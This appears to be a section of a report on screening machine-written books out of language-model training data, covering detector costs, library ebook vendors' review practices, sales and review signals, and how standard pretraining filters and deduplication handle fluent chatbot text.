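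Google could use its SynthID watermark to keep Gemini's writing out of its own training data. Other developers would need help from Google, and from every other company that watermarks text, to detect those watermarks. The EU's marking rules may make watermarks more common, but they can't add them to books already on sale. A corpus builder can therefore infer very little from the absence of a watermark, although finding one is strong evidence of machine writing.

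### What scanning costs

Scanning whole books is affordable for a large developer but expensive for most researchers. Pangram's list price in June 2026 was $0.05 per 1,000 words, or $3.75 for a 75,000-word novel. At that price, the 15,000 novels that Chakrabarty and colleagues could afford to test would cost about $56,000, and a million would cost $3.75 million. But Pangram offers credits to academic researchers.

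Pangram 4 costs about ten times as much. eesel AI's *Pangram pricing in 2026* lists it at $500 per million words, or $400 in bulk. Checking a million novels would cost $30 million at the bulk price. Visokay and colleagues found it too expensive to run on all 5.1 million web pages in their collection and used it only to check the free detectors.

A company that trains language models could build its own detector instead. Training Pangram 3.1 took three days on eight graphics processors, which is trivial for such a company. Most of the work would be collecting varied human writing and adding examples from every new chatbot.

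The free Pangram detector may also be good enough for whole books, despite its errors. It flagged 4.5% of old English-only web pages. At that rate, a human novel of 300 windows would have about 14 false flags, so rejecting every book with a flag would exclude nearly all human novels. The detector caught 72% of the machine text in RAID, so it would flag about 216 windows in a wholly machine-written novel of the same length. A cutoff of 25%, or 75 windows, would easily separate the two unless the errors were concentrated in a few books.

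### Testing only part of a book

Testing a few windows per book is the simplest way to save money. Reimers and Waldfogel's 1,000-word previews, about three windows each, are an extreme case. The table shows the chance that a random sample includes at least one machine-written window, assuming the detector makes no mistakes.

| Machine-written share of the book | 3 windows | 10 windows | 30 windows |
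|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 79% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 96% |
| 25% | 58% | 94% | over 99% |
| 50% | 88% | over 99% | over 99% |

Checking three windows per book catches most books written mainly by a chatbot but misses most that contain only a little machine text. Checking fewer windows also reduces false alarms. At the 0.04% false-positive rate per window, about 0.1% of human-written books would have at least one false flag in three windows, compared with 11% in 300.

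A preview comes from the start of the book, so it is not a random sample. A corpus builder with the full text should spread the sample across chapters.

Checking ten windows costs about 18 cents at Pangram's older price, but gives only a rough estimate of a book's score. If a book's true score is 15%, at least three of the ten windows would be flagged about 18% of the time, making the book appear to exceed 25%. A book with a true score of 50% would appear to fall below 25% about 5% of the time. A sample can also miss a single generated chapter, so the developer can't use it to decide which parts to remove.

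A developer could test ten windows from each book and scan the whole text only if the detector flags at least one. This would cut the cost by roughly two thirds for the mix of novels that Chakrabarty and colleagues found. It would catch nearly every book that was more than half machine-written but miss most of those in which a chatbot wrote only a few pages.

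## How library ebook vendors screen and select titles

Library ebook vendors rely more on people than on detectors to keep out machine-written books. OverDrive, which runs the Libby app, leaves the choice of titles to librarians. Hoopla opens its whole catalogue to library patrons, so its own analysts check suspicious titles first. Anyone building a training corpus could copy either approach, but Hoopla's published figures don't show how many machine-written books its analysts miss.

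### Why Hoopla is more exposed than OverDrive

Libraries that use OverDrive pick individual titles from its catalogue, and their patrons can borrow only those. Some libraries share this work. The North Olympic Library System (NOLS) in Washington State belongs to a consortium whose librarians select and buy titles for Libby. By contrast, NOLS staff told a patron in *Customer Comments November 2025* (2025) that they have no say in which titles Hoopla adds or removes.

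A library that joins Hoopla generally takes the entire catalogue and pays for each loan. When 404 Media's *AI-Generated Slop Is Already In Your Public Library* appeared in February 2025, libraries could restrict Hoopla's books only by capping the price of a loan, for example at $5, which does not keep out cheap machine-written books.

Someone selling a machine-written cookbook through OverDrive has to convince a librarian to spend part of a limited budget on it. On Hoopla, the seller only has to get the book past the vendor. Every library that offers Hoopla's full catalogue then offers the cookbook and pays each time a patron borrows it, though no one on the staff has seen it. Because machine-written books cost almost nothing to produce, a seller can add a hundred titles and profit from an occasional loan of each.

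Librarians who choose each title still make mistakes, because they often see little more than a cover and a description. American Libraries reports that Robin Bradford, a librarian in Washington State, accidentally bought an AI-narrated audiobook on OverDrive. Bradford then found in the library's collection more than 100 others with the same synthetic narrator, all thrillers from Lukeman Literary Management. Copyright records for the books mentioned AI-generated text. The company's president replied that a small portion of its titles were written by people with some AI assistance.

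Those copyright records could help a corpus builder find books that contain AI-generated text. Applicants must disclose such material when they register a work with the US Copyright Office, whose public database can then list "text generated by artificial intelligence" as excluded from the claim. A search for Lukeman's company returns more than 2,000 entries, many with this note. The entry for one thriller, *Fatal Choice*, lists the human-written share as 60% to 80%. Software could search for the phrase in bulk, but most self-published books have no entry because their authors never register them.

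University libraries can also receive AI text when ebooks are supplied in bulk. *Unexpected AI in the Collections* describes how University of California librarians found a new type of ebook, made from AI summaries of existing material, that no staff member had selected. The librarians raised the issue with a global academic publisher, so a filter aimed only at self-published books could miss such titles.

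### The Hoopla case

Library ebook platforms had trouble with unvetted books before ChatGPT. Currier quotes a March 2022 Library Journal report that Holocaust-denial ebooks were removed after librarians pointed them out. Librarians also called low-quality bulk content "vendor slurry", and had complained about AI-generated books to Hoopla's owner, Midwest Tape. *404 Media on Hoopla's AI Generated Content*, from the librarians' group Readers First, reports that the company essentially answered that libraries could suppress whatever they wanted if they identified it.

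404 Media published its investigation on February 4, 2025. One of its examples was *Fatty Liver Diet Cookbook*, credited to Magda Tangy, who had no other presence online. A company that detects faked images judged the author's photograph 85% likely to be AI-generated. Hoopla also carried hundreds of summaries of other people's books from the publisher IRB Media.

Hoopla responded within a week. According to a follow-up report by 404 Media, it emailed librarians on February 10 to promise a plan. In a second email on February 14, it said it had removed some publishers and authors whose books were poor, as well as summaries from all vendors, with exceptions such as the publisher of the CliffsNotes study guides. The liver cookbook disappeared, but about a dozen IRB Media summaries remained. A suspect biography of Elon Musk was still listed, though patrons could no longer borrow it.

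Removing summaries was a sensible first step because Hoopla did not have to establish whether a person or a machine had written each one. A corpus builder could do the same by searching for titles that contain "summary of", which is easy to do. Deduplication won't reliably catch a summary that paraphrases a popular book. This title filter will also remove some useful study guides written by people, which is why Hoopla needed exceptions.

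Removing the books that journalists had found did not solve the wider problem. *Public libraries confronted with influx of AI-generated audiobooks* (Genson, 2025) reported in April that a library in Birmingham, Michigan, had been finding AI-generated books on Hoopla. In September, Clayton Cheever, who runs a Massachusetts library, told American Libraries that librarians could block books by list or through a Hoopla representative, but there was far too much content to go through. Hoopla has since given libraries better tools and expanded its own screening.

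### How Hoopla screens a title now

Hoopla asks publishers and aggregators to identify AI-generated material, but acknowledges that some are unable or unwilling to do so. It therefore sends every title from an aggregator to content review before adding it to the catalogue. Titles that come directly from publishers don't automatically go through this review.

Hoopla's software and staff then look for warning signs. In a more recent account, Hoopla lists unusual sentence structures, doubtful authors, abnormal page counts, odd publication patterns and inconsistent cover art. Only checking the sentence structures requires the book's text. A corpus builder could look for the other signs before buying a book, using the catalogue record, the cover and a web search.

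A sudden change in an author's output is probably one of the better signs of machine-written books. Salt Lake County Library's *Library Board Minutes* (2026) record a case from a Hoopla conference of an author who went from about six books a year to ninety, which led to checks on quality and accuracy. Comparing authors with their own past output avoids flagging novelists who have always written quickly, but it doesn't work for a new pen name, which has no past output.

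A trained analyst reviews every flagged title and decides whether Hoopla should take it. When Hoopla rejects one, it tells the supplier why, so that the supplier can improve later submissions. The explanations could help an aggregator identify an account that repeatedly sends junk, but they could also show a determined seller which signs to avoid.

Libraries can apply their own rules to the titles that Hoopla accepts. Hoopla's Collection Management Tool lets staff see or remove AI-generated and AI-narrated titles, which it identifies from publishers' labels and Hoopla's own flags. Staff can narrow the list by genre, format, licence or publication date. A library can also opt out of everything that publishers have tagged as AI-generated. If a librarian or patron reports a suspicious title, Hoopla investigates and may remove or reclassify it.

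Human review is expensive at this scale. If analysts spent five minutes on each of 20,000 titles a month, which is not long enough to read a chapter, they would need about 1,670 hours, or roughly ten full-time staff. Reviewing a million books this way would take 83,000 hours and cost about $3.3 million at $40 an hour, close to the cost of scanning a million entire novels at Pangram's older price. A corpus builder would save money only by using cheap flags to choose which books people review.

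### What Hoopla's refusal rate means

In January 2026, Hoopla declined nearly 20,000 titles "for being AI-generated or low-quality", and it reported that it "onboarded" more than 75,000 that month. It refused about 21% of the roughly 95,000 titles it considered if the 75,000 were only the titles it accepted, or about 27% if the 75,000 included the refusals.

Neither percentage is the share of submissions that were machine-written, because Hoopla counts badly made human books in the same total. Hoopla also handles audiobooks, so it may have refused some titles because they had a synthetic narrator.

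The refusal rate also does not measure accuracy. Suppose that suppliers submitted 95,000 titles and Hoopla refused 20,000 of them, or 21%. If 15,000 of the submitted titles were machine-written and Hoopla refused all of those and 5,000 poor human-written ones, the accepted titles would contain no machine-written books. If instead 40,000 were machine-written and Hoopla refused 12,000 of those and 8,000 human-written ones, 37% of the accepted titles would be machine-written.

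Hoopla could find out which is closer to the truth by running a detector on the full text of a few hundred randomly chosen accepted titles and a few hundred refused ones. A corpus builder with a similar process should do this from the start. With a sample of 500 accepted titles, an estimate that 10% were machine-written would be accurate to within about three percentage points, not counting the detector's own errors.

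### Library policies on AI-generated books

Libraries disagree about whether to buy AI-generated books at all, and their reasons for refusing them differ. The North Olympic system was among the first to address AI in its collection policy. Readers First's *eBooks, Collection Development Policies & AI* summarises the reasons given by Sarah Morrison, a North Olympic librarian, including doubts about quality and the unfairness to authors whose pirated books developers used to train the models. A library may therefore refuse a well-written book out of fairness to authors.

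Jacobs, Huggard and Wegner, three librarians at Salt Lake County Library, described a proposed policy on AI-generated material in *Generative AI and Collection Development Policies*, a January 2026 webinar hosted by WebJunction, a training site for library staff. Under the proposal, the library would accept material made partly or wholly with AI if it met the usual criteria, but would examine its quality and accuracy more closely. The library's board unanimously adopted a similar policy on May 18, 2026.

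The board minutes give several reasons for not banning AI-generated material. A ban could exclude authors with disabilities who use assistive AI tools, and some audiobooks may exist only with AI narration. Staff still reject bad books. They returned a Michael Jackson biography that contained fabrications, and withdrew a picture book about Chinese New Year that had vague text and pictures of a two-headed snake and a badly drawn hand.

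Jacobs and colleagues also quote the policies of three other libraries, which appear below with Salt Lake County's and one from a university. The *Collection Development Policy* of Northern Michigan University's Olson Library is among the strictest because the library also generally avoids self-published books.

| Library | Policy on AI-generated books |
|---|---|
| Richmond Hill | Does not reject a book only because AI generated it; tries to record AI use in the catalogue |
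| Salt Lake County | Accepts them if they meet the usual standards, with extra scrutiny |
| Waterloo | Makes reasonable efforts not to buy them; labels any it finds later; accepts AI-assisted books |
| Jasper-Dubois County | Does not buy or accept books written mainly by AI |
| Olson Library | Generally avoids them, along with self-published books |

The stricter policies are hard to enforce. Nick Tanzi, a library technology consultant, told American Libraries that the worst policy is one "you can't enforce, or that you enforce very unevenly", and blamed suppliers who don't disclose AI use. Salt Lake County's proposal included recording AI use in the catalogue when possible. By May, staff had decided to put quality ahead of labelling, because publishers don't record AI use consistently and checking thousands of titles a year would take too long.

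*AI in Library Collections*, from the Wisconsin library system IFLS, asks staff to report suspicious titles to a help desk. IFLS specialists research each one, and if they conclude that it probably contains AI-generated content and the library wants to keep it, they note the suspicion in the catalogue. This keeps the work manageable by limiting it to books that somebody has already questioned, but a plausible machine-written novel may never receive a note.

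### Independent authors and censorship

Screening can hurt self-published authors. Hoopla cites an estimate that they sold nearly half of all ebook units in 2024, compared with 20% for the five biggest publishers. They mostly reach libraries through aggregators, so the automatic review mainly affects their books. A first-time author's 100-page book with a homemade cover and no author website would show several of Hoopla's warning signs. Hoopla sends its reasons for rejecting a book to the supplier, so a wrongly rejected author may depend on an aggregator to pass them on.

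Librarians, too, sometimes wrongly suspect that a book is machine-written. Some staff at Salt Lake County suspected that AI had produced *A Day at the Beach: What Could Go Wrong?* because of its odd illustrations and awkward wording. Jacobs and colleagues found a detailed author biography, a real photograph, active social media accounts and a credited illustrator. They found no sign of AI in anything the author had published about the book, and the library kept it.

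*AI-generated slop is already in your public library* (Willison, 2025) points out that librarians' opposition to censorship also makes it difficult for them to solve the problem by removing listings. But a library with a limited budget has to turn down most books, and turning down a cookbook because its recipes are wrong is different from suppressing a book's opinions. The censorship objection is stronger when a vendor refuses a book, because the book is then unavailable to all of the vendor's libraries, including any that want it.

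Most critics of Hoopla wanted more choice for libraries rather than a ban. An excerpt in Slashdot's *AI-Generated Slop Is Already In Your Public Library* reports that none of the librarians 404 Media interviewed wanted to exclude books only because AI had generated them. Sarah Lamdan of the American Library Association argued that libraries should be able to select or omit such books, and that catalogues should identify them clearly. Readers First wanted AI content to be available only to libraries that asked for it, and said few or none would. In practice, this comes close to banning books labelled as AI-generated.

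The censorship objection is much weaker for a training corpus, because leaving a book out doesn't stop anyone from reading it. Many authors would be pleased to be left out, judging by Draft2Digital's survey. Wrongly excluding a human author costs that person money if the developer pays for books. It also leaves gaps in the training data, since self-published authors cover local history, unusual hobbies and small communities that large publishers ignore.

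### Choosing what to admit or what to refuse

OverDrive's customers work from an admission list, so a book is left out until someone chooses it. Hoopla originally used something closer to a blocklist, with books included until someone objected. The difference matters most for books that nobody has examined, which are far more common now that one person can publish hundreds of titles a year.

In an invented example of the trade-off, a developer has a million new ebooks, half of them machine-written. A good blocklist would keep 98% of the human-written books and 20% of the machine-written ones. A strict admission list would keep 10% of the human-written books and 0.5% of the machine-written ones.

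| Method | Human-written books kept | Machine-written books kept | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 500,000 | 500,000 | 50% |
| Blocklist | 490,000 | 100,000 | 17% |
| Admission list | 50,000 | 2,500 | 5% |

The admission list produces a much cleaner collection but excludes nine in ten human-written books. A developer with plenty of older text may accept that loss, but one who needs recent nonfiction probably can't. One compromise is to admit books that librarians have chosen and run a detector on the rest.

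A developer could build such an admission list from library holdings. Jacobs and colleagues advise selectors to check in WorldCat whether other public libraries own a book, and a developer could require, for example, that five library systems had each chosen it. Copies from Hoopla shouldn't count, because a library can offer a Hoopla title without choosing it. Libraries in a consortium should count as one. Libraries take time to acquire new books, so the list would always be least complete for the latest titles.

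The fact that a library owns a book is better evidence that the book is useful than that a person wrote it. Salt Lake County's library knowingly owns *I Am Code*, a book of AI-generated poems, and *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*, a prizewinning Japanese novel whose author said that ChatGPT wrote about 5% of it. Few developers would mind training on the novel, but a developer who wants no AI text at all would still need to check the books that librarians chose.

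### Reviewers' decisions as training labels

Analysts' decisions could also train a classifier to screen books automatically. Hoopla made decisions on at least 75,000 titles in January 2026 alone, which would provide many training examples. The classifier could use a book's catalogue record, cover and sample text to estimate whether an analyst would reject it. Analysts would then need to review only the uncertain cases.

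Hoopla's decisions would need some work before they could be used to train a classifier. The label "AI-generated or low-quality" combines two judgements, so a classifier trained on it might reject clumsy human prose while accepting polished machine prose. Analysts should record the two judgements separately, along with their confidence in each. They should also keep legal, ethical and budgetary reasons out of the labels, since a library may refuse a book for reasons unrelated to its text.

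The accepted titles are a bigger problem. Many passed only because nothing about them looked suspicious, so a classifier trained to treat them all as human-written would learn to repeat the original screening mistakes. A developer can reduce this problem by having analysts review a random sample of unflagged books and running a text detector on the same sample. This would also show how often the flags miss machine-written text.

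A developer should test the classifier on authors and publishers missing from its training examples. Otherwise it may score well by memorising names such as IRB Media, then fail when the same people publish under a new imprint. The classifier will also need new examples regularly, because sellers can fix a strange cover or an implausible page count much more easily than they can write a good book.

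## Reader reviews, sales and search ranking as filters

Vendors' analysts can look closely at only a small share of new books, but readers buy or ignore every book on sale. They also rate books and sometimes write reviews accusing the author of using a chatbot. Readers buy fewer copies of machine-written books, but the difference is too small for a corpus builder to filter them out well by keeping only popular titles, and it is shrinking.

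### How well AI-heavy novels sell

Chakrabarty and colleagues matched the self-published novels they had tested to daily Amazon sales figures supplied by a major publisher. They counted each novel's sales from its first pre-orders until 90 days after release, so that older books would not gain from having been on sale longer.

| AI text in the novel | Share of titles | Share of sales | Share of revenue | Share of the top 5% by early sales |
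|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 73% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | 17% |
| More than 25% (AI-heavy) | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 10% |

On average, an AI-heavy novel sold about half as many copies as one with no AI text. Novels that were between a quarter and a half AI text sold roughly three quarters as many copies as those with none, while novels that were more than half AI text sold a little under half as many. Novels with only light AI text sold close to the average for the whole sample, so sales are almost useless for finding them.

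Even a very high sales threshold would let some AI-heavy novels through. The highest-earning one sold 80,431 copies in its first year and brought in $643,000 before Amazon's cut, and 14 others earned at least $220,000 each.

### What a bestseller filter would do

If a developer kept only the top 5% of these novels by early sales, the ratio of novels with no AI text to AI-heavy novels would rise from 3.1 (62.9 ÷ 20.0) to 7.3 (73 ÷ 10), a factor of about 2.3.

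That is a small gain given how many novels with no AI text the filter discards. The top 5% contains 773 novels, of which about 564 have no AI text and about 77 are AI-heavy. The full sample has 9,068 novels with no AI text, so the filter discards about 94% of them.

Even a mediocre detector would do much better. If it caught 90% of AI-heavy novels and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, removing the flagged novels would cut the ratio of AI-heavy novels to others about tenfold and lose 1% of the human writing.

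A much looser filter, such as one that drops only books hardly anyone buys, would lose fewer readable books written by people. The study of novels can't show how well such a filter works, because the team excluded titles with almost no sales before testing the text.

### Ratings and the author's earlier record

Most developers can't get daily sales figures, but anyone can see how many ratings a book has on Amazon, and Reimers and Waldfogel found that this number closely tracks sales. In their sample of ebooks on all subjects, books with AI text averaged 5.9 ratings, compared with 81.9 for books without it. This 14-fold difference is overstated, partly because the books without AI text include some from 2020 to 2022, which had years longer to collect ratings. After adjusting for age and comparing books from the same category and month, the economists found that books with AI text had about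 61% fewer ratings.

Star ratings are less useful. Books with AI text averaged 4.22 stars and the others averaged 4.46, a difference too small to use for judging whether an individual book contains AI text.

Most of the popularity gap between books with and without AI text comes from who uses AI. Reimers and Waldfogel compared the two kinds of book in eight narrow categories, such as women sleuths and US travel. When both books were by the same author, the gap was only 35% to 40% as large as it was between books in general. Newcomers and authors whose earlier books had attracted few readers were more likely to adopt AI. A popularity filter therefore works largely by excluding inexperienced authors, including those who write every word themselves.

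Whether an author published before 2023 may be a better signal than current sales. In those eight categories, more than 40% of the recent books by authors who first published after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% of those by authors who had published earlier. The odds that a book has no detected AI text are therefore about six times as high for established authors as for newcomers. This ratio is not directly comparable with the 2.3 for bestsellers, because the economists counted any AI text in a preview. They also left out established authors with more than ten books, so the result may not hold for the most prolific. But an author's pre-2023 record is harder to manipulate than a sales rank, because publishing more books now cannot change it.

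This filter would still exclude every new human author, and more than half of the newcomers' books might be worth keeping. Like other author filters, it works poorly with pen names.

### Why sales are becoming less informative

In the novel study, AI-heavy books' share of the sample's sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. Much of this increase reflects the growing number of such books. By mid-2026 all the sampled novels had been released, and 20% of them were AI-heavy, so their share of sales roughly matched their share of titles. But AI-heavy novels are newer on average, and new releases probably sell faster than old ones, so an AI-heavy novel may still sell less well than another novel of the same age.

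AI-heavy novels also reached higher sales ranks. Chakrabarty and colleagues listed the 25 best-ranked novels in their sample for each genre and quarter. By the end of the study, 31% of the new entrants to these lists were AI-heavy, up from almost none. Because the lists come from a random sample, they include books that rank well below the top 25 in Amazon's whole store.

Novels with no AI text still earned the most per book, but their lead narrowed between the 2023 and 2025 releases, largely because their earnings fell in seven of the eight genres. The lead was also smaller in genres where more novels were available through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's reading subscription, perhaps because subscribers pay nothing extra to try an unfamiliar author. That explanation is tentative because there are only eight genres to compare.

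The gap between AI and human books has also narrowed somewhat in nonfiction. Reimers and Waldfogel studied eight categories, including economics, history and travel as well as fiction. They estimate that a typical AI book from 2023 would get about 11% as many ratings as a typical human one, compared with about 22% for 2025 releases. The gap also shrank among books by the same author, and an author's experience with AI did not clearly explain the change. They attribute it to better language models.

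If models keep improving, readers may stop avoiding machine-written prose. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon asked three chatbots and writers from leading American writing programmes to imitate famous authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Readers compared the excerpts without knowing who had written them. The 516 general readers tended to judge the chatbots' excerpts better written, while the 28 readers with writing degrees strongly preferred the human ones. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, at a median cost of $81 per author, both groups preferred its excerpts.

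The extra training also made the excerpts harder to detect. Pangram flagged 97% of the excerpts from ordinary prompts but only 3% of those from the specially trained models. Pangram has since updated its detector, and a good excerpt is much easier to produce than a good novel. Still, a book written this way could pass both a sales filter and a detector, and the sales study would have counted it as free of AI text.

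### Reviews that accuse a book of being AI-written

Written reviews can be more specific than sales figures. Dibia collected 863 one- to three-star reviews, mostly ones that other customers had found helpful, from the Amazon pages of 78 bestsellers in early 2026. A language model scored how strongly each review alleged that AI had written the book, and a manual check of 50 reviews confirmed nearly all its decisions.

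Only 38 reviews (4.4%) made the allegation. Among reviews of books about generative AI, 13 of 37 (35.1%) did, but all 13 were about the same three titles. In the other categories, the rate ranged from 0.8% for American history to 5.7% for gardening.

Some of these accusations are just a way of calling a book bad. One reviewer of a gardening handbook wrote only that it "Feels like it was written by AI." Two others blamed AI for books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Reviewers also seem more likely to blame AI when the book is about AI. Among reviews that complained strongly of shallow content, 13.0% of those for books in the AI categories also blamed AI, compared with 4.4% for gardening, history and self-help. Books about AI may contain more machine-written text, but their readers may also be quicker to think of chatbots. A filter that counted every accusation would therefore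 be unfair to people who write about AI.

Accusations are more convincing when several reviewers make them independently and cite evidence that others can check. Reviewers of one herbal guide said that the author did not exist and that the photographs showed the wrong plants. Eight of the 78 books drew at least two accusations, and reviewers of four of those eight also cited checkable evidence. A corpus builder could require both conditions before acting on reviews. Nobody knows how accurate this rule would be, because Dibia did not establish which of the books were machine-written.

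A book's average star rating can hide repeated accusations of AI authorship. *The ChatGPT Millionaire*, the most-accused book in the study, had 4.1 stars and 4,603 reviews, although 9 of the 18 critical reviews that Dibia collected for it alleged AI authorship. A corpus builder who wants to use this evidence has to read the reviews or have software read them.

The larger problem is that most machine-written books have few readers who could flag them. These books average six ratings, so many probably have no written reviews. Goodreads users also compile public lists of suspected "AI slop", which could cover books that few Amazon customers review. But a list that gives no reasons has the same weakness as a vague review, and an author could use it to attack a rival.

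### Whether people can recognise machine-written text

Experiments give little reason to trust the average reader's suspicion that a text is machine-written. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), participants rated short pieces of news by how likely a machine was to have written them, and gave human and machine text almost the same scores. Small models that anyone can download fooled them as well as GPT-4o did. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such research, includes a study of 63 university lecturers who correctly identified 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

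People who regularly write with chatbots are far better at spotting machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, gave annotators articles of under 1,000 words, half written by people and half by chatbots. Four annotators who seldom or never used chatbots for writing caught 57% of the machine-written articles but also wrongly flagged about half of the human ones. Yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. In the same test, five frequent users caught 93% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones.

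The frequent users were even more accurate when they voted. The majority of the five was wrong about only one of 300 articles, some of which the researchers had paraphrased or disguised to avoid detection. One of the five, working alone, caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, then OpenAI's newest model, and none of the disguised ones. The five had no training for the task, but they knew which words and sentence patterns chatbots overuse. All the machine-written text came from 2024 models, so people may be less accurate on text from current ones.

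The experts and the Amazon reviewers sometimes drew opposite conclusions from a book's grammar. Russell and colleagues report that the experts associated flawless grammar with chatbots and small mistakes with people, while several of the reviewers in Dibia's study cited bad grammar or poor editing as signs of AI. Some of those reviewers may have been reading the output of older models, but a corpus builder should give little weight to an accusation based only on clumsy sentences.

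Experts are too expensive to screen a whole corpus. Russell and colleagues paid each annotator $2 per article, so a panel of five cost $10 for fewer than 1,000 words. Pangram's older detector cost 5 cents for 1,000 words and nearly matched the panel's accuracy on the same articles. A panel makes more sense for checking a detector on a few hundred passages, or for reviewing a disputed book whose author deserves an explanation.

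### Showing suspected books lower in search results

A store or library app can also keep a suspected book in its catalogue but show it lower in search results, which is called downranking. Search software typically scores each book on how well it matches the query, and often on its popularity too, and downranking reduces that score. Readers can still find the book by searching for its exact title, so wrongly downranking a book does less damage than wrongly removing it.

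Search ranking matters because people mostly look at the first results. Jennie Rose Halperin, who runs the advocacy group Library Futures, told Vice that disinformation ebooks on Hoopla would be less noticeable on the tenth page of results than on the first.

Hoopla's search was promoting low-quality titles in 2024 instead of downranking them. Library Futures' *Hoopla's Content Problem* (2024) describes a search for the novelist Kristin Hannah that returned four seemingly AI-generated summaries of one of her books, *The Nightingale*. The first result for Colleen Hoover was a reading list that misspelled her name as "Colleen Hover". Michael Blackwell, a library director in Maryland, tried some of the searches and got similar results. In a discussion he started with *Library Future's Take on Hoopla's Content Problem* (2024), he later reported that the reading list included a link to a PayPal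 page and that a search for "liver diet" returned 209 titles.

In September 2024, staff from more than 60 American libraries discussed Hoopla with Library Futures. According to the group's *Hoopla's Junk Content Problem* (2024), they said that poor material dominated search results when libraries added Hoopla's books to their own catalogues, and that they could not tell how Hoopla's search worked. Neither document measures how much of the material was machine-written. The group ran a handful of searches and judged the books by their appearance, without using a detector.

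Some of the worst search results did not involve AI. A Hoopla search for "homosexuality" listed books endorsing conversion therapy first, while the first result in WorldCat was a collection of essays with differing views. Downranking machine-written books would not have fixed the Hoopla results. Favouring books that many librarians had chosen might have improved both this search and searches that returned machine-written books.

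Hoopla has since described its progress mainly in terms of removing books. Hoopla's *Straight Download Episode 15 Summary* (2026) reports that more than 3,400 books arrive each day, that it blocks about 300 of them over quality concerns, and that it has removed more than 220,000 titles from the catalogue. The share of books blocked is much lower than in January 2026, though the two counts may not cover the same kinds of title. These figures don't measure where the remaining junk appears in search results.

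It is also unclear whether Amazon's ranking takes AI use into account. Amazon has authors' declarations of AI use and could use them to lower a book's position without telling buyers. The available evidence is indirect. Dibia found that bestsellers accused of AI authorship had a median position of 5.5 in their category, compared with 7 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. But the study included only bestsellers, so it could not detect a penalty that kept books off the lists.

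Sales ranks can't show whether Amazon downranks AI-heavy novels in search results and recommendations, because they reflect how many copies customers bought. Chakrabarty and colleagues could not see Amazon's choices about search and recommendations, or the effect of paid advertising. Amazon might be downranking some AI-heavy novels that still sell through adverts or an author's existing following. But any such penalty has not stopped these novels from taking a growing share of the top sales ranks in the sample.

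Search placement also affects sales, so a book on the first page of results will sell more copies than an equally good one on the tenth. If a store downranks books it suspects are machine-written, their sales will fall even when the suspicion is wrong. A developer who counted those low sales as further evidence of machine writing would be counting the store's suspicion twice.

### Sampling a book less often

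A corpus builder can do something similar to downranking by downweighting a suspected book, which means sampling it less often in training. At half weight, the model sees the book about once instead of twice. A human author's book that the filter wrongly suspects therefore still contributes something to training.

Downweighting can't make up for a weak signal, however. Suppose a developer keeps the top 5% of the sampled novels by early sales at full weight and halves the weight of the rest. AI-heavy novels would still make up about 19.5% of the mix, down from 20.0%, and the novels with no AI text would lose nearly half their total weight. Halving the weight of only the novels that the detector found to be AI-heavy would reduce their share to about 11%.

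Downweighting a book in training data also has less effect than ranking it low in a store's search results. Hardly any customers will read a book listed on the tenth page, but a model trained on a thousand machine-written novels at half weight still learns from the equivalent of 500.

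## What standard pretraining filters do with machine-written books

The filters that corpus builders usually apply before training mostly don't remove machine-written books. The filters' rules look for spam, gibberish and repetition, which fluent chatbot text lacks. Some quality classifiers, the small models that score documents, were even trained with chatbots' answers as examples of good text.

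### Two invented books in a real pipeline

The Allen Institute for AI released its Olmo 3 language models along with their training data and code, which makes them a good test case. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each filtering step. The main training mix contains 5.9 trillion tokens. About 76% come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, 14% from academic PDFs, and most of the rest from code and mathematics. The mix has no collection of commercial books, so a self-published book gets in mainly if someone posts its text on the web.

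Suppose that in early 2024 someone had a chatbot write a romance novel and a guide to the Azores, then posted both on a website, one chapter per page. The pipeline started with 252.6 billion pages crawled between 2013 and the end of 2024, extracted the text from each, and applied these rules.

| The pipeline removes | Share of all pages removed | Effect on a chapter of either book |
|---|---|---|
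| Pages with blocked words in the address | 0.9% | None, unless the site's name looks like spam |
| Very short or very long pages | 40.4% | None, though a whole novel on one page might be too long |
| Pages with too many symbols or too few letters | 22.1% | None |
| Pages that repeat themselves | 12.5% | None |
| Lines of digits or stock phrases, and pages with little else | 2.8% | The guide might lose a bus timetable |
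| Pages not in English | 2.4% | None |
| Pages with under five sentences, or at least 20% suspicious ones | 3.7% | None |

The rules removed about 85% of the pages, but nearly every chapter of both books would probably survive.

Some of these checks are easy to pass. The language rule, for example, uses a small model to estimate whether a page is in English, and the page needs a score of at least 0.65. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes a page in FineWeb, another open web corpus, that came from Nepenthes, a tool that traps web crawlers in a maze of nonsense. The page described the Red Sox playing the Dutch, but FineWeb's language filter scored it as English with a confidence of 0.985. When the researchers reproduced all of FineWeb's filters, only 3.0% of such pages got through. But a coherent novel has none of the defects that caused the other 97% to be filtered out.

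Cost is one reason to rely on simple rules. Running this stage of the Olmo 3 pipeline on all 252.6 billion pages cost about $11,300 in computing time. At Pangram's older price, the same amount would pay to check about 3,000 novels.

### Why deduplication misses fresh wording

Next, the pipeline removes copies. It gives each page a hash, a number calculated from the text, and keeps one page for each hash. This step cut the corpus from 38.7 billion pages to 12.8 billion. It would delete a second copy of the Azores guide but keep the first.

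To find near-copies, the pipeline uses a method called MinHash, which treats a document as a set of short, overlapping runs of tokens, in this case five tokens long. The similarity of two documents is the share of runs that they have in common, known as the Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = (runs in both A and B) ÷ (runs in A, B or both)

Billions of documents are too many to compare pair by pair, so filters use MinHash, which *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) explains. A hash function turns every run of text in a document into a number, and the software keeps only the smallest number. It repeats this with many different hash functions. The more runs two documents share, the more of their smallest numbers match.

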